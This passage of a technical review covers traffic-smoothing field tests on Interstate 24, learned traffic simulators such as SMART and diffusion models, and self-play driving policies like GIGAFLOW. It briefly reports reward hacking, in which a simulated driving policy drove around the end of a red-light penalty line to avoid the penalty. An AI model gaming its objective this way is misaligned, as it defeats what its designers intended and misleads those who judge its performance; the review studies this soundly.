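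The vehicles then forced a larger change. The project could get nearly 100 cars, mostly Nissan Rogues, only if the policy worked through their factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead up to a chosen speed. The policy now selected that speed and one of three gap settings, of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. It no longer observed the leader's speed or the exact gap, only whether there was a car within about 80 metres. One neural network drove below 60 mph and another above. The final reward was

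$$r_t = 1 - c_1 \bar{E}_t - c_2 a_t^2 - c_3 P_t - c_4 (v_t - v^*_t)^2$$

As before, $P_t$ is 1 when the gap is too small or too large, but $\bar{E}_t$ is now the average fuel burned by the automated car and the human-driven cars behind it. The project calculated this with a smoothed fuel model without gear changes, because an optimiser could otherwise exploit the shift points of one particular vehicle. The last term compares the car's speed $v_t$ with a target speed $v^*_t$ from a central server, the Speed Planner. The server used traffic data that was about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes and over stretches of 500 to 800 metres.

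Another rule kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 mph. This setting is only an upper limit, so in traffic slower than 20 mph Nissan's own system must have done most of the driving, except for choosing the gap.

Jang and colleagues simulated the final controller with 4 per cent of cars automated. Behind a lead trace with a strong wave, their fuel economy figures imply 17 or 23 per cent less fuel per mile, depending on the version of the Speed Planner. The saving was about 3 per cent in a bottleneck and zero in free-flowing traffic. On another congested trace, fuel economy rose by 9 per cent. These results cover too few traces and vary too widely to give a single expected saving on the highway.

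### What the test of November 2022 measured

The test ran on weekday mornings from 14 to 18 November, but only Friday went roughly as planned.

| Day | Cars with the trained controller | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | Over 80 cars on ordinary cruise control; Speed Planner faults |
| Tuesday | 8 | Main fleet stayed off the road because of bad weather |
| Wednesday | Over 80 | Speed Planner offline for about 10 minutes |
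| Thursday | Over 80 | Speed Planner slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 | No faults listed |

Cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway tracked every vehicle, recording about 600,000 tracks each morning. Jang and colleagues could not say how the same traffic would have behaved without the controlled cars, and they considered the days too different to compare directly. They do show Tuesday as an uncontrolled baseline for Friday, but the weather on Tuesday was bad and eight test cars were using the trained controller. For their main analysis, they sorted vehicles by distance to the nearest active controlled car ahead. Speed, variation in speed and estimated fuel consumption were lowest close behind a controlled car and rose steadily with distance.

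Smoothing would produce this pattern, but it could also appear if the controllers did nothing. If one car in 50 is controlled, controlled cars are on average 1 kilometre apart in a jam with 20 metres of road per car, and 3 kilometres apart in free-flowing traffic with 60 metres per car. Vehicles a short distance behind a controlled car are therefore more likely to be in a jam, where speeds are low and vary less than in the mixture of jammed and free-flowing traffic further back.

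The fuel figures have a similar problem. The cameras cannot measure fuel, so the researchers estimated it from the slope of the road and each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration. They report the rate of consumption at each moment, and slower cars generally burn less per second even when they burn no less per mile.

Jang and colleagues also made a comparison that reduces the difficulty by including only vehicles below 23 m/s, on Friday between 7 and 8 am. They measured the joint spread of speed and acceleration by the determinant of the covariance matrix, which was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The area of the corresponding ellipse grows with the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16 per cent smaller for the nearer group. This comparison is more convincing, though the nearer group may still have been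 in denser traffic. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

The Speed Planner makes it harder to tell how much the trained policy contributed, because a car that only obeyed good speed advice might also have smoothed the traffic. Simulations in the same article suggest that the advice is not essential. Over ten scenarios, a controller with access to downstream traffic data saved 16.6 per cent of energy on average, and a neural network that imitated it using only local observations saved 14.5 per cent. However, that network was not the controller used on the highway, and the highway data do not separate the planner's effect from the policy's.

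*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) provides a better comparison, for a single car in the same test. The car's controller, which was not trained by reinforcement learning, calculated three accelerations at each moment and used the lowest: one that kept it safe if the car ahead braked hard, one that moved it towards a target speed, and one that anticipated the next movements of the car ahead. On Wednesday morning, the variance of speed over the 1.4 kilometres behind this car was half that in front of it. The traffic in front and behind was on the same road at nearly the same time, so day-to-day changes in demand cannot explain the difference. But this was one run, with more than 80 other controlled cars on the highway, and waves also strengthen and weaken for reasons unrelated to the car.

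The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres behind the car, and the oscillations returned at about 600 metres. Real drivers evidently rebuild waves, as string-unstable IDM drivers do, but perhaps faster. The mildly unstable IDM driver in the earlier example, with $a = 1$ m/s², enlarges a wave by 0.6 per cent per car. At that rate, undoing a halving of the variance would take about 58 cars, or 1.3 kilometres at 10 m/s. Either the drivers on Interstate 24 amplified waves more strongly, or something else, such as lane changes, created new ones.

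For training, the simulated followers apparently only needed to amplify waves and pass them back along the line. IDM drivers do this without reproducing the full variety of human acceleration, and the policies trained among them ran on real cars and left traffic that at least looks calmer. How much fuel they saved depends on how fast the waves grow. If real waves recover within 600 metres, controlled cars have to be close together, but Hayat and colleagues expected only 1 to 3 per cent of vehicles to be automated, compared with 4 per cent in the simulations.

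### When another driver takes the gap

A smoothing controller keeps a gap in front of the car and lets it shrink when traffic slows. On a highway with four or five lanes, other drivers can move into that gap. Stern and colleagues had already noted that large gaps may encourage lane changes on such roads.

Suppose an automated car at 20 m/s keeps the three-second gap seen in the four-car test, which is 60 metres. A 5-metre car moves into the middle, leaving 27.5 metres in front of the automated car. If the automated car drives 2 m/s slower than the new leader, it needs about 16 seconds to restore the 60-metre gap. Every car behind it has to slow down too, which is the kind of disturbance the controller is meant to remove. If another car then moves into the new gap, the process starts again. An automated car that follows closely avoids this but loses most of its ability to absorb waves.

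The effect of cut-ins depends on how often they happen, which the published tests do not establish. In 2021, other vehicles kept cutting in and out of the line of test cars, but Lichtle and colleagues could not count them because the cars had sensors only for the vehicle directly ahead. Their replay assumed that cut-ins would occur at the same moments whichever controller was driving, which they acknowledge is imperfect. This assumption favours a controller that leaves wide gaps, because an IDM car that followed more closely might have had fewer cut-ins. The team also expected cut-ins to reduce the savings on a real road.

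A lane-change model based on recordings solves this problem only partly. The recordings show how often drivers move into the gaps that ordinary drivers leave, but a smoothing car leaves gaps that ordinary drivers seldom leave in dense traffic. The camera data from November 2022 could help, since they cover all lanes and include the controlled cars. Researchers could compare how often vehicles cut in ahead of controlled cars and ahead of ordinary cars in the same lane at the same speed. However, the average track lasts only 18 seconds, so following one controlled car through several cut-ins would require joining many tracks.

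## Drivers learned from recorded traffic

Engineers with recordings of real traffic can simulate drivers without an equation for their behaviour. The simplest method, log replay, moves each car exactly as it was recorded, which preserves the hesitations and odd habits that the IDM leaves out. Replayed cars cannot respond, though, so even a modest departure from the recording can cause a collision. For example, if a recorded car is 15 metres behind and the trained policy drives 2 m/s slower than the recorded human did, the replayed car hits the policy's car after 7.5 seconds. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the web page for the company's simulation challenge, gives this inability to respond as the reason for building simulated drivers.

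Tan, Lambert and colleagues (2025) point out in *SceneDiffuser++* that a car that changes its route or speed may also soon be on an empty street, because the recording covers only the traffic around the original car.

Log replay remains popular for testing because the traffic is the same in every run. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes reactive traffic as essential for training but uses log replay for evaluation, to keep errors in the simulated drivers from affecting the tested model's results.

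### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning replaces the fixed paths with a model that chooses actions. Given $N$ recorded pairs of a state $s_i$ and the human's action $a_i$, training minimises a loss that Rahmani and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the model's choice is from the human's. Every state in this sum is one that a human driver reached. The model therefore gets no practice in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

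Suppose a cloned driver drifts 2 cm further to the side than the human in each half-second step. An open-loop test puts the car back on the recorded path before every prediction, so the error never exceeds 2 cm. In a closed loop, the offset carries over from one step to the next:

$$e_{k+1} = g\,e_k + 2 \text{ cm}$$

The factor $g$ describes how the model drives when it is off the path. If the model neither corrects the offset nor makes it worse, $g = 1$ and the car is 32 cm off after eight seconds. If the unfamiliar position leads to larger mistakes, with $g = 1.2$, the offset reaches 1.75 metres, which puts the car well over the lane line. A driver that removes a fifth of its offset at each step, with $g = 0.8$, never gets more than 10 cm off. All three drivers would have the same error in the open-loop test.

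### How SMART generates traffic

Early learned simulators often adapted models designed to forecast trajectories. According to *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026), these often fell short in closed-loop tests, and a model called Trajeglish then treated simulation like language modelling, repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is one item from a fixed list, such as a word or part of a word. In *SMART*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a model that several later simulators build on.

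The tokens in SMART are short movements. Wu and colleagues cut recorded trajectories into half-second pieces, group similar pieces together and keep one representative of each group. One token might mean driving straight at 10 m/s, and another turning slightly left while braking. The public version has 2,048 tokens, according to *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024).

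Each recorded path then becomes a sequence of tokens. For every half second, the program starts from where the previous token ended and picks the token that ends closest to the car's recorded position, so later tokens can make up for earlier rounding errors. The program also cuts the roads on the map into segments of at most 5 metres and turns them into tokens of their own.

For each road user, a neural network takes in the user's earlier movements, the road nearby and the other road users within 50 metres. It combines these inputs through attention, which lets it give more weight to those that matter most, and then assigns a probability to every motion token. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and 2.30 for 10 per cent.

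Probabilities over tokens are useful when drivers in the same situation make different choices. If half the drivers at a fork go left and half go right, a model that outputs a single path and minimises squared error will average the two paths and steer into the divider. A token model can give each branch a probability of 50 per cent.

The simulator draws one token for each road user, moves every road user forward by half a second, adds the new tokens to the history and repeats. An eight-second simulation takes 16 rounds. Wu and colleagues report an average of under 10 milliseconds per round, about 50 times faster than real time. That is quick for testing but slow for reinforcement learning. At that speed, simulating Apple's 9,500 years of driving one scene at a time would take 190 years, although running many scenes in parallel would shorten this greatly.

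Within each round, the program draws the tokens independently, so two cars can both start moving into the same gap. Neither reacts until the next round, by which time a car at 20 m/s has travelled 10 metres. The program also usually excludes unlikely tokens. In their challenge entry, Zhang and colleagues drew only from the 48 most probable ones. This prevents some absurd movements but may remove the rarest human ones.

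### Training on the model's own drives

Researchers have long tried to correct compounding error by letting the model drive during training. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network learns to distinguish simulated driving from recorded driving, and the driver model is rewarded when that network classifies its driving as recorded. Multi-agent versions train many simulated drivers together, so that each also learns from situations created by the others' mistakes. *Symphony* used a loss of this kind. Zhang and colleagues describe GAIL as prone to unstable training and to mode collapse, in which the model produces only a few of the behaviours in the data. They also say that such methods do not perform well in Waymo's challenge.

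Wu and colleagues instead disturbed the recorded tokens at random, so that SMART's input would include cars slightly off their paths. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small validation set using the realism score, the Waymo challenge's overall measure of how well simulated driving matches recorded driving. The score fell from 0.7581 to 0.7556, where higher is better. Zhang and colleagues think random disturbances fail because they aren't based on the mistakes the model actually makes.

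Training on the model's own mistakes raises a different problem. The simulated driver may go straight on at a junction where the recorded driver turned left. Going straight may be realistic, but a training target that pulls the car back to the recorded path would teach it to swerve across the junction.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this with CAT-K ("closest among top K"). At each step, the program chooses, from the model's $K$ most probable tokens, the one that brings the car closest to its recorded position. The simulated car thus follows the recorded route while making errors typical of the model. The training target is the token, out of the whole vocabulary, that would bring the car closest to the next recorded position. In the drifting example, the model learns a smaller $g$ from these targets.

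If $K$ equals the vocabulary size, the car follows the recording as closely as the tokens allow, and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning. If $K$ is 1, the car always takes the model's most likely action and may leave the recorded route. On the small validation set, $K = 32$ raised the score from 0.7581 to 0.7616, while $K = 5$ lowered it to 0.7423. Sampling from the five most likely tokens, without choosing the one closest to the recording, lowered it to 0.6478.

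In the 2024 challenge, a SMART model with 7 million parameters scored 0.7591. Zhang and colleagues raised the score to 0.7671 by tuning the model thoroughly, and to 0.7702 with CAT-K. The 0.0031 gain from CAT-K is smaller than the gain from tuning, but it exceeds what SMART gained from becoming 14 times larger.

### Reinforcement learning for realism

CAT-K trains the model to choose the right token, but it penalises a small error that causes a collision no more than an equally small error on an empty road. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the outcome of a whole simulated drive. Here it trains the proxy driver itself, and the reward depends on how realistically the driver behaves.

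Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, use the realism score as the reward. The score applies to a group of simulated versions of the same scene, so it does not show which of them was good. To find out, they leave out one version at a time and recalculate the score. If $M_{-i}$ is the score without version $i$, that version's reward is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} M_{-j} - M_{-i}$$

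Suppose there are four versions, and the scores without each one are 0.78, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.79, which average 0.78. The score without the second version is 0.01 below the average, so that version gets +0.01. The fourth gets −0.01 because the score without it is 0.01 above the average. A penalty keeps the model close to the original SMART model during this training.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) uses a simpler reward to train its model, SMART-R1. The reward is the score minus a fixed threshold of 0.77, so training reinforces behaviour that scores above the threshold and discourages behaviour that scores lower. The reinforcement learning stage comes between two rounds of CAT-K because it can make a model forget some of what it learned from recordings.

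| Method | What the extra training favours | Score before | Score after | Version of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | Returning to the recorded path | 0.7591 | 0.7702 | 2024 |
| RLFTSim | Simulations that raise the group's score | 0.7824 | 0.7867 | 2025, with full marks for traffic lights |
| SMART-R1 | CAT-K, plus simulations that score above 0.77 | 0.7814 | 0.7858 | 2025 |

Comparisons between rows are unreliable because they use different versions of the score. Within each study, reinforcement learning adds little to CAT-K alone. It raises the score from 0.7856 by 0.0011 in Ahmadi and colleagues' comparison, and from 0.7846 by 0.0012 in Pei and colleagues' comparison.

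SMART-R1's gain is also sensitive to the choice of algorithm and threshold. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms made the model worse, and moving the threshold from 0.77 to 0.76 or 0.78 removed nearly all the benefit of the reinforcement stage or reversed it. Pei and colleagues ran these comparisons on 2 per cent of the validation scenes, and the differences are often under 0.002. Ahmadi and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.0003 on all 44,097 scenes, which implies about 0.0023 on a 2 per cent sample. Comparing models on the same scenes reduces the uncertainty, but the smallest differences could still be due to chance.

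A small change in the realism score can accompany a larger change in behaviour. On a validation sample, RLFTSim raised the score only from 0.7769 to 0.7818, but the collision rate fell from 5.67 to 4.53 per cent. Safer simulated drivers do not necessarily drive more like humans, however. When Ahmadi and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, collisions fell just as far but the realism score did not improve.

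Recorded human driving scores 0.8293 on this measure, so RLFTSim closed about 9 per cent of the gap. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that progress may have slowed partly because the score measures realism imperfectly.

### Planning the whole scene with diffusion

The main alternative to predicting tokens is diffusion, a method best known from image generators. A diffusion simulator represents a scene as a large array of numbers that holds each road user's position, heading and size at every time step. During training, the program mixes a recorded scene $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

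$$z_t = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi t}{2}\right)x + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi t}{2}\right)\epsilon$$

At $t = 0$ the array is the original recording, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. A neural network learns to recover the recording from mixtures of the two. To generate traffic, the program starts from pure noise. It has the network estimate the clean scene, mixes slightly less noise into that estimate than before, and repeats until no noise is left. The program keeps the known past fixed at every step, so the network fills in only the future.

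Because the network fills in all the paths together, one car's plan to enter a gap can fit with another car's plan to leave it open. SMART cannot coordinate cars this way within a round, because it draws their tokens independently. But planning all the paths together is risky when one of the cars is the autonomous car under test. Tan and colleagues warn of collusion in an earlier simulator, SceneDiffuser, where one model produced both the autonomous car and the traffic around it. The traffic might then make room for a manoeuvre before any real driver could have seen it coming.

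Waymo requires entries to its challenge to model the autonomous car separately from everyone else. At each step, both parts of the model receive the same history but generate their next moves independently. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) uses a similar separation. The autonomous car follows its own policy, while the diffusion model plans several steps for the surrounding drivers, executes only the beginning of that plan, then replans from the new situation.

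SceneDiffuser++ extends diffusion to whole trips. The array indicates whether each road user is present and visible at each time step, so cars can enter, leave or disappear behind a bus. The model also generates traffic lights. It learns this from 9.1-second clips, which are too short to cover a complete trip but contain enough arrivals, departures and light changes to learn from. Tan and colleagues had to get larger maps because the originals covered only the area the recording car could reach in 9.1 seconds.

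Diffusion models need many passes through the network for each plan. Pei and colleagues describe diffusion as slow and weak at capturing interactions, although they were promoting a competing method. In the 2024 challenge results that Wu and colleagues list, the diffusion model VBD scored 0.7200 and the small SMART model scored 0.7591. That comparison predates SceneDiffuser++ and covers only eight seconds of driving, so it does not show which method is better for long trips.

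### What the recordings lack

These models depend on what the recordings contain. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has about 487,000 training clips, but Wu and colleagues note that public datasets typically cover only a few hundred hours of driving in particular urban areas. A person who drives for an hour a day reaches that total within a year, and most people go much longer without a crash. The recordings also include the driving of surrounding cars, but crashes are still rare. Most collisions in traffic generated by these models are therefore modelling errors. A collision rate of 4.53 per cent over eight seconds would be far too high for human drivers, even if inaccuracies in the recorded positions and sizes account for part of it.

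The clips are also short. A model in the Waymo challenge is given about one second of history and must simulate the next eight. One second of history is too short to show whether a driver has been tailgating for five minutes or is losing patience after waiting half a minute for a gap. The challenge also excludes road users who arrive after the simulation starts.

The recorded positions are sensor estimates, and small errors in them become large errors in the speed and acceleration calculated from them. Suppose positions are measured ten times a second and are alternately 5 cm too far forward and 5 cm too far back. A car moving at constant speed would then appear to alternate between 1 m/s too fast and 1 m/s too slow, accelerating and braking at 20 m/s². Smoothing removes such errors, but it can also make real, sudden braking look gentler than it was.

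Wu and colleagues tested how well SMART carries over to new places by training it only on nuPlan, another public dataset, and evaluating it on Waymo's recordings. It scored 0.7210, compared with 0.7591 after training on Waymo data. They attribute part of the drop to differences in the accuracy of positions and headings. After one round of further training on Waymo data, its scores for interactions and for keeping to the road matched those of a model trained only on Waymo data. This suggests that much of what SMART learns applies across cities. Local habits, such as how long drivers keep going after a light turns red, may still not show up in an average score.

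In Waymo's dataset, every recorded driver was near a car carrying conspicuous sensors. Some people may keep their distance from such a car, and others may cut in because they expect it to brake. Researchers cannot measure this effect from the recordings, which contain no traffic without the sensor car. Fixed cameras like those on Interstate 24 avoid the problem but cover only one place.

### Why imitation need not teach a driver to respond

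Recordings show what drivers did after another car acted, but that car's driver had reasons for acting at that moment. More data of the same kind would not solve this further problem, which matters especially for reinforcement learning.

Suppose half the drivers on a busy road ease off when they see a car waiting to merge and half do not, and that human drivers merge only in front of those who ease off. In the recordings, every driver behind a merging car makes room:

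$$P(\text{makes room} \mid \text{a human merged}) = 1$$

A driver model can fit these recordings perfectly by learning to brake whenever a car merges in front of it. A policy trained with this model then learns that it can merge in front of anyone. If it does the same on a real road, there is only a 0.5 probability that the driver behind is willing to make room.

The model could predict better if it took into account whether the driver behind had already slowed down. But in this example, no recording shows a car merging in front of a driver who had not slowed down. The model's prediction for that case therefore depends on how the neural network extrapolates, and networks that fit the recordings equally well could predict different responses.

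Fine-tuning does not supply the missing cases. CAT-K deliberately keeps the simulated cars near their recorded paths. RLFTSim and SMART-R1 compare simulated behaviour with the one recorded future, in which the merging driver had chosen someone who would let them in. These methods can make a model better at staying in its lane and avoiding collisions without improving its response to a merge that no human would have attempted.

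*AutoWorld* (2026) tested learned traffic based on nuPlan by having a separate rule-based planner drive one of the cars. The collision rate between that car and the simulated traffic was 34.5 per cent with an earlier simulator, Nexus, and 10.5 per cent with AutoWorld. AutoWorld's score for physically plausible movement fell from 94.9 when it controlled every car to 89.4 when the planner drove one. The collision rates do not show whether the planner or the simulated drivers were at fault.

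Recordings would be more informative if a test car sometimes varied its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the drivers around it. If the car chose at random when to begin merging, the data would include responses from drivers behind it who were unwilling to make room. But on public roads, that would mean deliberately cutting in front of people who are not ready. Only mild variations, such as small changes in speed or following distance, are likely to be acceptable, so the riskiest manoeuvres would still lack data.

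## Drivers produced by self-play and pulled toward human data

Recordings of human driving don't show how a driver would respond to a merge that no human would attempt. Self-play can produce such a response, because the driver behind the merging car is a copy of the same policy and also loses reward in a collision. The copies improve together, so the traffic becomes more demanding. *TerraZero* (2026), which trains driving policies without human demonstrations, describes this as an automatic curriculum.

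Self-play also lets a policy practise recovering from mistakes, which behaviour cloning does not. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), two versions of the same driving model start close to the edge of the road. The version trained in self-play slows down and steers back towards its lane, while the cloned version steers too little and leaves the road. One example is weak evidence, but a plausible explanation for the difference is that cars often get into such positions during self-play.

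### Why copies can settle on the wrong convention

Suppose a car on a main road and a car on a side road reach a junction at the same time, and each driver can go or wait. Reaching the destination is worth 1 and a collision −1. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, so a driver who waits one second for the other car gets about 0.9 for reaching the destination. If both wait, neither reaches their destination. The main-road driver's return comes first in each cell of the table.

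| | Side-road driver goes | Side-road driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road driver goes | −1, −1 | 1, 0.9 |
| Main-road driver waits | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes. In each, one driver goes and the other waits, and either driver would do worse by changing behaviour alone. Traffic law gives priority to the main-road driver, but the rewards do not, since the drivers' combined reward is 1.9 in both outcomes.

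Chance can decide which outcome the training reaches. If main-road drivers go with probability $p$, a side-road driver expects a reward of $1-2p$ from going and $0.9p$ from waiting, so going is better when $p$ is below about 0.34. If main-road drivers happen to hesitate often enough early in training, side-road drivers learn to pull out, and main-road drivers then learn to wait.

This reversed convention works perfectly when all the drivers are copies of the same policy. On a real road where main-road drivers go 95 per cent of the time, a policy that pulls out of the side road has an expected return of −0.9, compared with about 0.86 for one that waits.

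Self-play can teach cars conventions that human drivers don't share. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that self-play gives cars no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. Cars trained with copies of themselves may also drive closer together than human reaction times allow. Cornelisse and colleagues note that self-play has produced conventions that work badly with human partners in games such as Diplomacy. Chess does not have this problem because one player's gain is the other's loss, so an optimal strategy guarantees a certain result against any opponent.

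### GIGAFLOW

One response is to put more conventions into the reward and to vary the drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did both in Apple's run of 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. It ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. It randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored eight artificial maps with 136 kilometres of road in total. Road users started in random places and travelled to random destinations. A single neural network with six million parameters controlled all of them, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

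The reward for road user $i$ is a weighted mixture of terms:

$$r_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\, r_k$$

Each term $r_k$ covers one aim, such as keeping to the lane or obeying red lights, and the random weight $w_{i,k}$ sets how much that aim matters to road user $i$. Each road user's policy receives its own weights as input but cannot observe the others' weights. A car approaching a green light therefore cannot tell whether the crossing driver has a large penalty for running a red light or almost none, so it does better if it allows for both.

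This reward already contains several human conventions. Every lane on the map has a direction, so the lane terms largely determine which side of the road to use. Other skills took a lot of practice. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, counted across all road users, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion they could merge, though those in the leftmost lane usually failed, and merging from that lane was still unreliable after 10 billion. The full run lasted more than a trillion steps. To avoid training on uneventful driving, the program discarded samples whose results were close to its predictions, which made up as much as 80 per cent of the total.

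The policy was trained without any human driving data, but it beat the best specialised systems on three public benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator built on Waymo's recordings). In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged nine of these unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, and blamed the other six on pedestrians who did not react and drivers who ran red lights. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they considered only five of these both avoidable and the policy's fault.

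The paper describes these benchmarks as tests among human drivers, but rules controlled the other vehicles in all three. nuPlan and Waymax used variants of the IDM. The road layouts and starting positions came from real traffic, but the other vehicles' responses did not. The policy's best-known result, an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from driving among copies of itself. Copies that had settled on the reversed junction rule could achieve the same average.

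### What a smaller reproduction got wrong

Sisask and colleagues trained their two policies for Tartu with a reward similar to GIGAFLOW's, but with networks a tenth of the size and much less experience. On three sets of CARLA routes, their driving scores were 17 to 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW. The comparison somewhat favours GIGAFLOW because it was trained on variants of CARLA's maps.

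Some failures came from how the simulator represented traffic lights. A red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. The policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction without a penalty. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. It accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues watched. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which counts as a violation in CARLA but not in their simulator. They could not explain why GIGAFLOW had so few violations, since they believed its traffic-light reward was very similar.

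Their junction test closely resembles the game above. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one encounter. The copies had learned to avoid each other largely without regard to priority. A human on the main road would expect to go first, and a policy that pulled out of the side road would depend on that person braking.

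The policies also behaved unusually around pedestrians. When a pedestrian was using a crosswalk, the car stopped in 14 per cent of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent, and cut across in front in the rest. Driving behind pedestrians avoids a collision but may alarm them, and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

Sisask and colleagues also measured whether random reward weights produce different drivers. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although fewer than a fifth of random pairs of vehicles include one. But among vehicles with a weight above 0.25 for leaving the road, those with higher weights left it just as often, so a wide range of weights can produce a much narrower range of behaviour.

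Longer training might remove some of these problems, and GIGAFLOW's results suggest that it does. Sisask and colleagues also propose more specific rewards, such as a penalty for being in the junction while the light is red. But they had not found a general way to compute whether a car had yielded at a stop line, so they could not reward yielding. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

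### Later systems without demonstrations

*TerraZero* also uses self-play without demonstrations, but it criticises GIGAFLOW for using only artificial maps and uniform vehicle dynamics. The criticism of the maps is fair, although GIGAFLOW's policy also did well on real ones. The criticism of the dynamics is harder to reconcile with Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' description, in which trucks and bicycles have different turning radii.

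*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning for about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. It outscored GIGAFLOW by 94.25 to 93.80 on nuPlan's main set of scenes with reactive traffic. By default, the policy controls only one car in each training scene, and the surrounding vehicles follow the IDM or their recordings. Its training goals are positions that the recorded car later reached, so training uses some information about human driving even though the policy does not imitate human actions.

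Adding self-play improved the nuPlan results only slightly. Xiaomi's team still uses self-play for the version it deploys on real roads, arguing that rule-based and replayed vehicles do not respond as real drivers do. The team attributes the small gain to the benchmark, where the reactive traffic consists of IDM drivers. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the benchmark provides little evidence for using self-play.

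### Adding an anchor

The other response to the convention problem uses human data to influence which solution self-play finds. An engineer first fits an anchor to recorded driving, usually by behaviour cloning, and then freezes it. Self-play starts from a random policy and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

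where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\tau$ is the anchor and $o$ is what a car observes.

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ pursues the reward. PPO stands for proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The main part of its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A\big)\big]$$

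Here $A$ measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, changing a probability by more than 20 per cent in the favourable direction in one update brings no further gain.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's:

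$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policy and the anchor are identical. If the anchor waits with probability 0.9 in the side-road car's position, the divergence is 0.04 for a policy that waits with probability 0.8 and 1.76 for one that waits with probability 0.1. It grows without limit as the policy's probability of waiting approaches zero.

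The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty matters relative to the reward. Setting it to zero gives plain self-play, while a very large value gives a copy of the anchor. Since both junction conventions earn the same total return, even a small penalty can decide between them. The expectation is over the situations the policy itself reaches, so the penalty applies even where no human drove and the anchor's predictions may be poor.

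### From HR-PPO to SPACeR

Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced this approach to driving with human-regularised PPO, or HR-PPO. They fitted the anchor to 30 minutes of driving and used a slightly different weighting, with $(1-\lambda)$ on the PPO loss and $\lambda$ on the penalty. In 10,000 new scenes where all the other vehicles followed their recordings, the collision rate was 27.3 per cent for plain self-play and 14.7 per cent for HR-PPO, but the share of cars leaving the road rose from 7.0 to 9.3 per cent. These policies crashed far too often for real use, but they had trained in only 200 scenes and for about 140 million steps.

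*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger anchor, a SMART model fine-tuned with CAT-K. It adds a reward for actions that the anchor considers likely and reverses the KL divergence to $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. Suppose half of human drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. For a policy that always goes left, the reversed divergence is 0.69, whereas the original divergence would be infinite. The reversed penalty therefore lets the policy commit to one human option, but still heavily penalises actions that humans almost never take.

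SPACeR's realism score was 0.741, compared with 0.716 for HR-PPO and 0.710 for plain self-play in the same test. Most of the improvement came from the KL penalty. Adding it to the goal reward gave 0.73, while adding the reward for likely actions gave 0.69. The quality of the anchor mattered little, since an anchor that scored only 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732. This suggests that the anchor must indicate roughly which actions are human but does not need to drive well itself.

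| | HR-PPO | SPACeR | Spiced self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Cloned from 30 minutes of driving | Fine-tuned SMART model | Cloned from 10 minutes to 30 hours of driving |
| Scenes used for self-play | 200 | 10,000 | Up to 50,000 |
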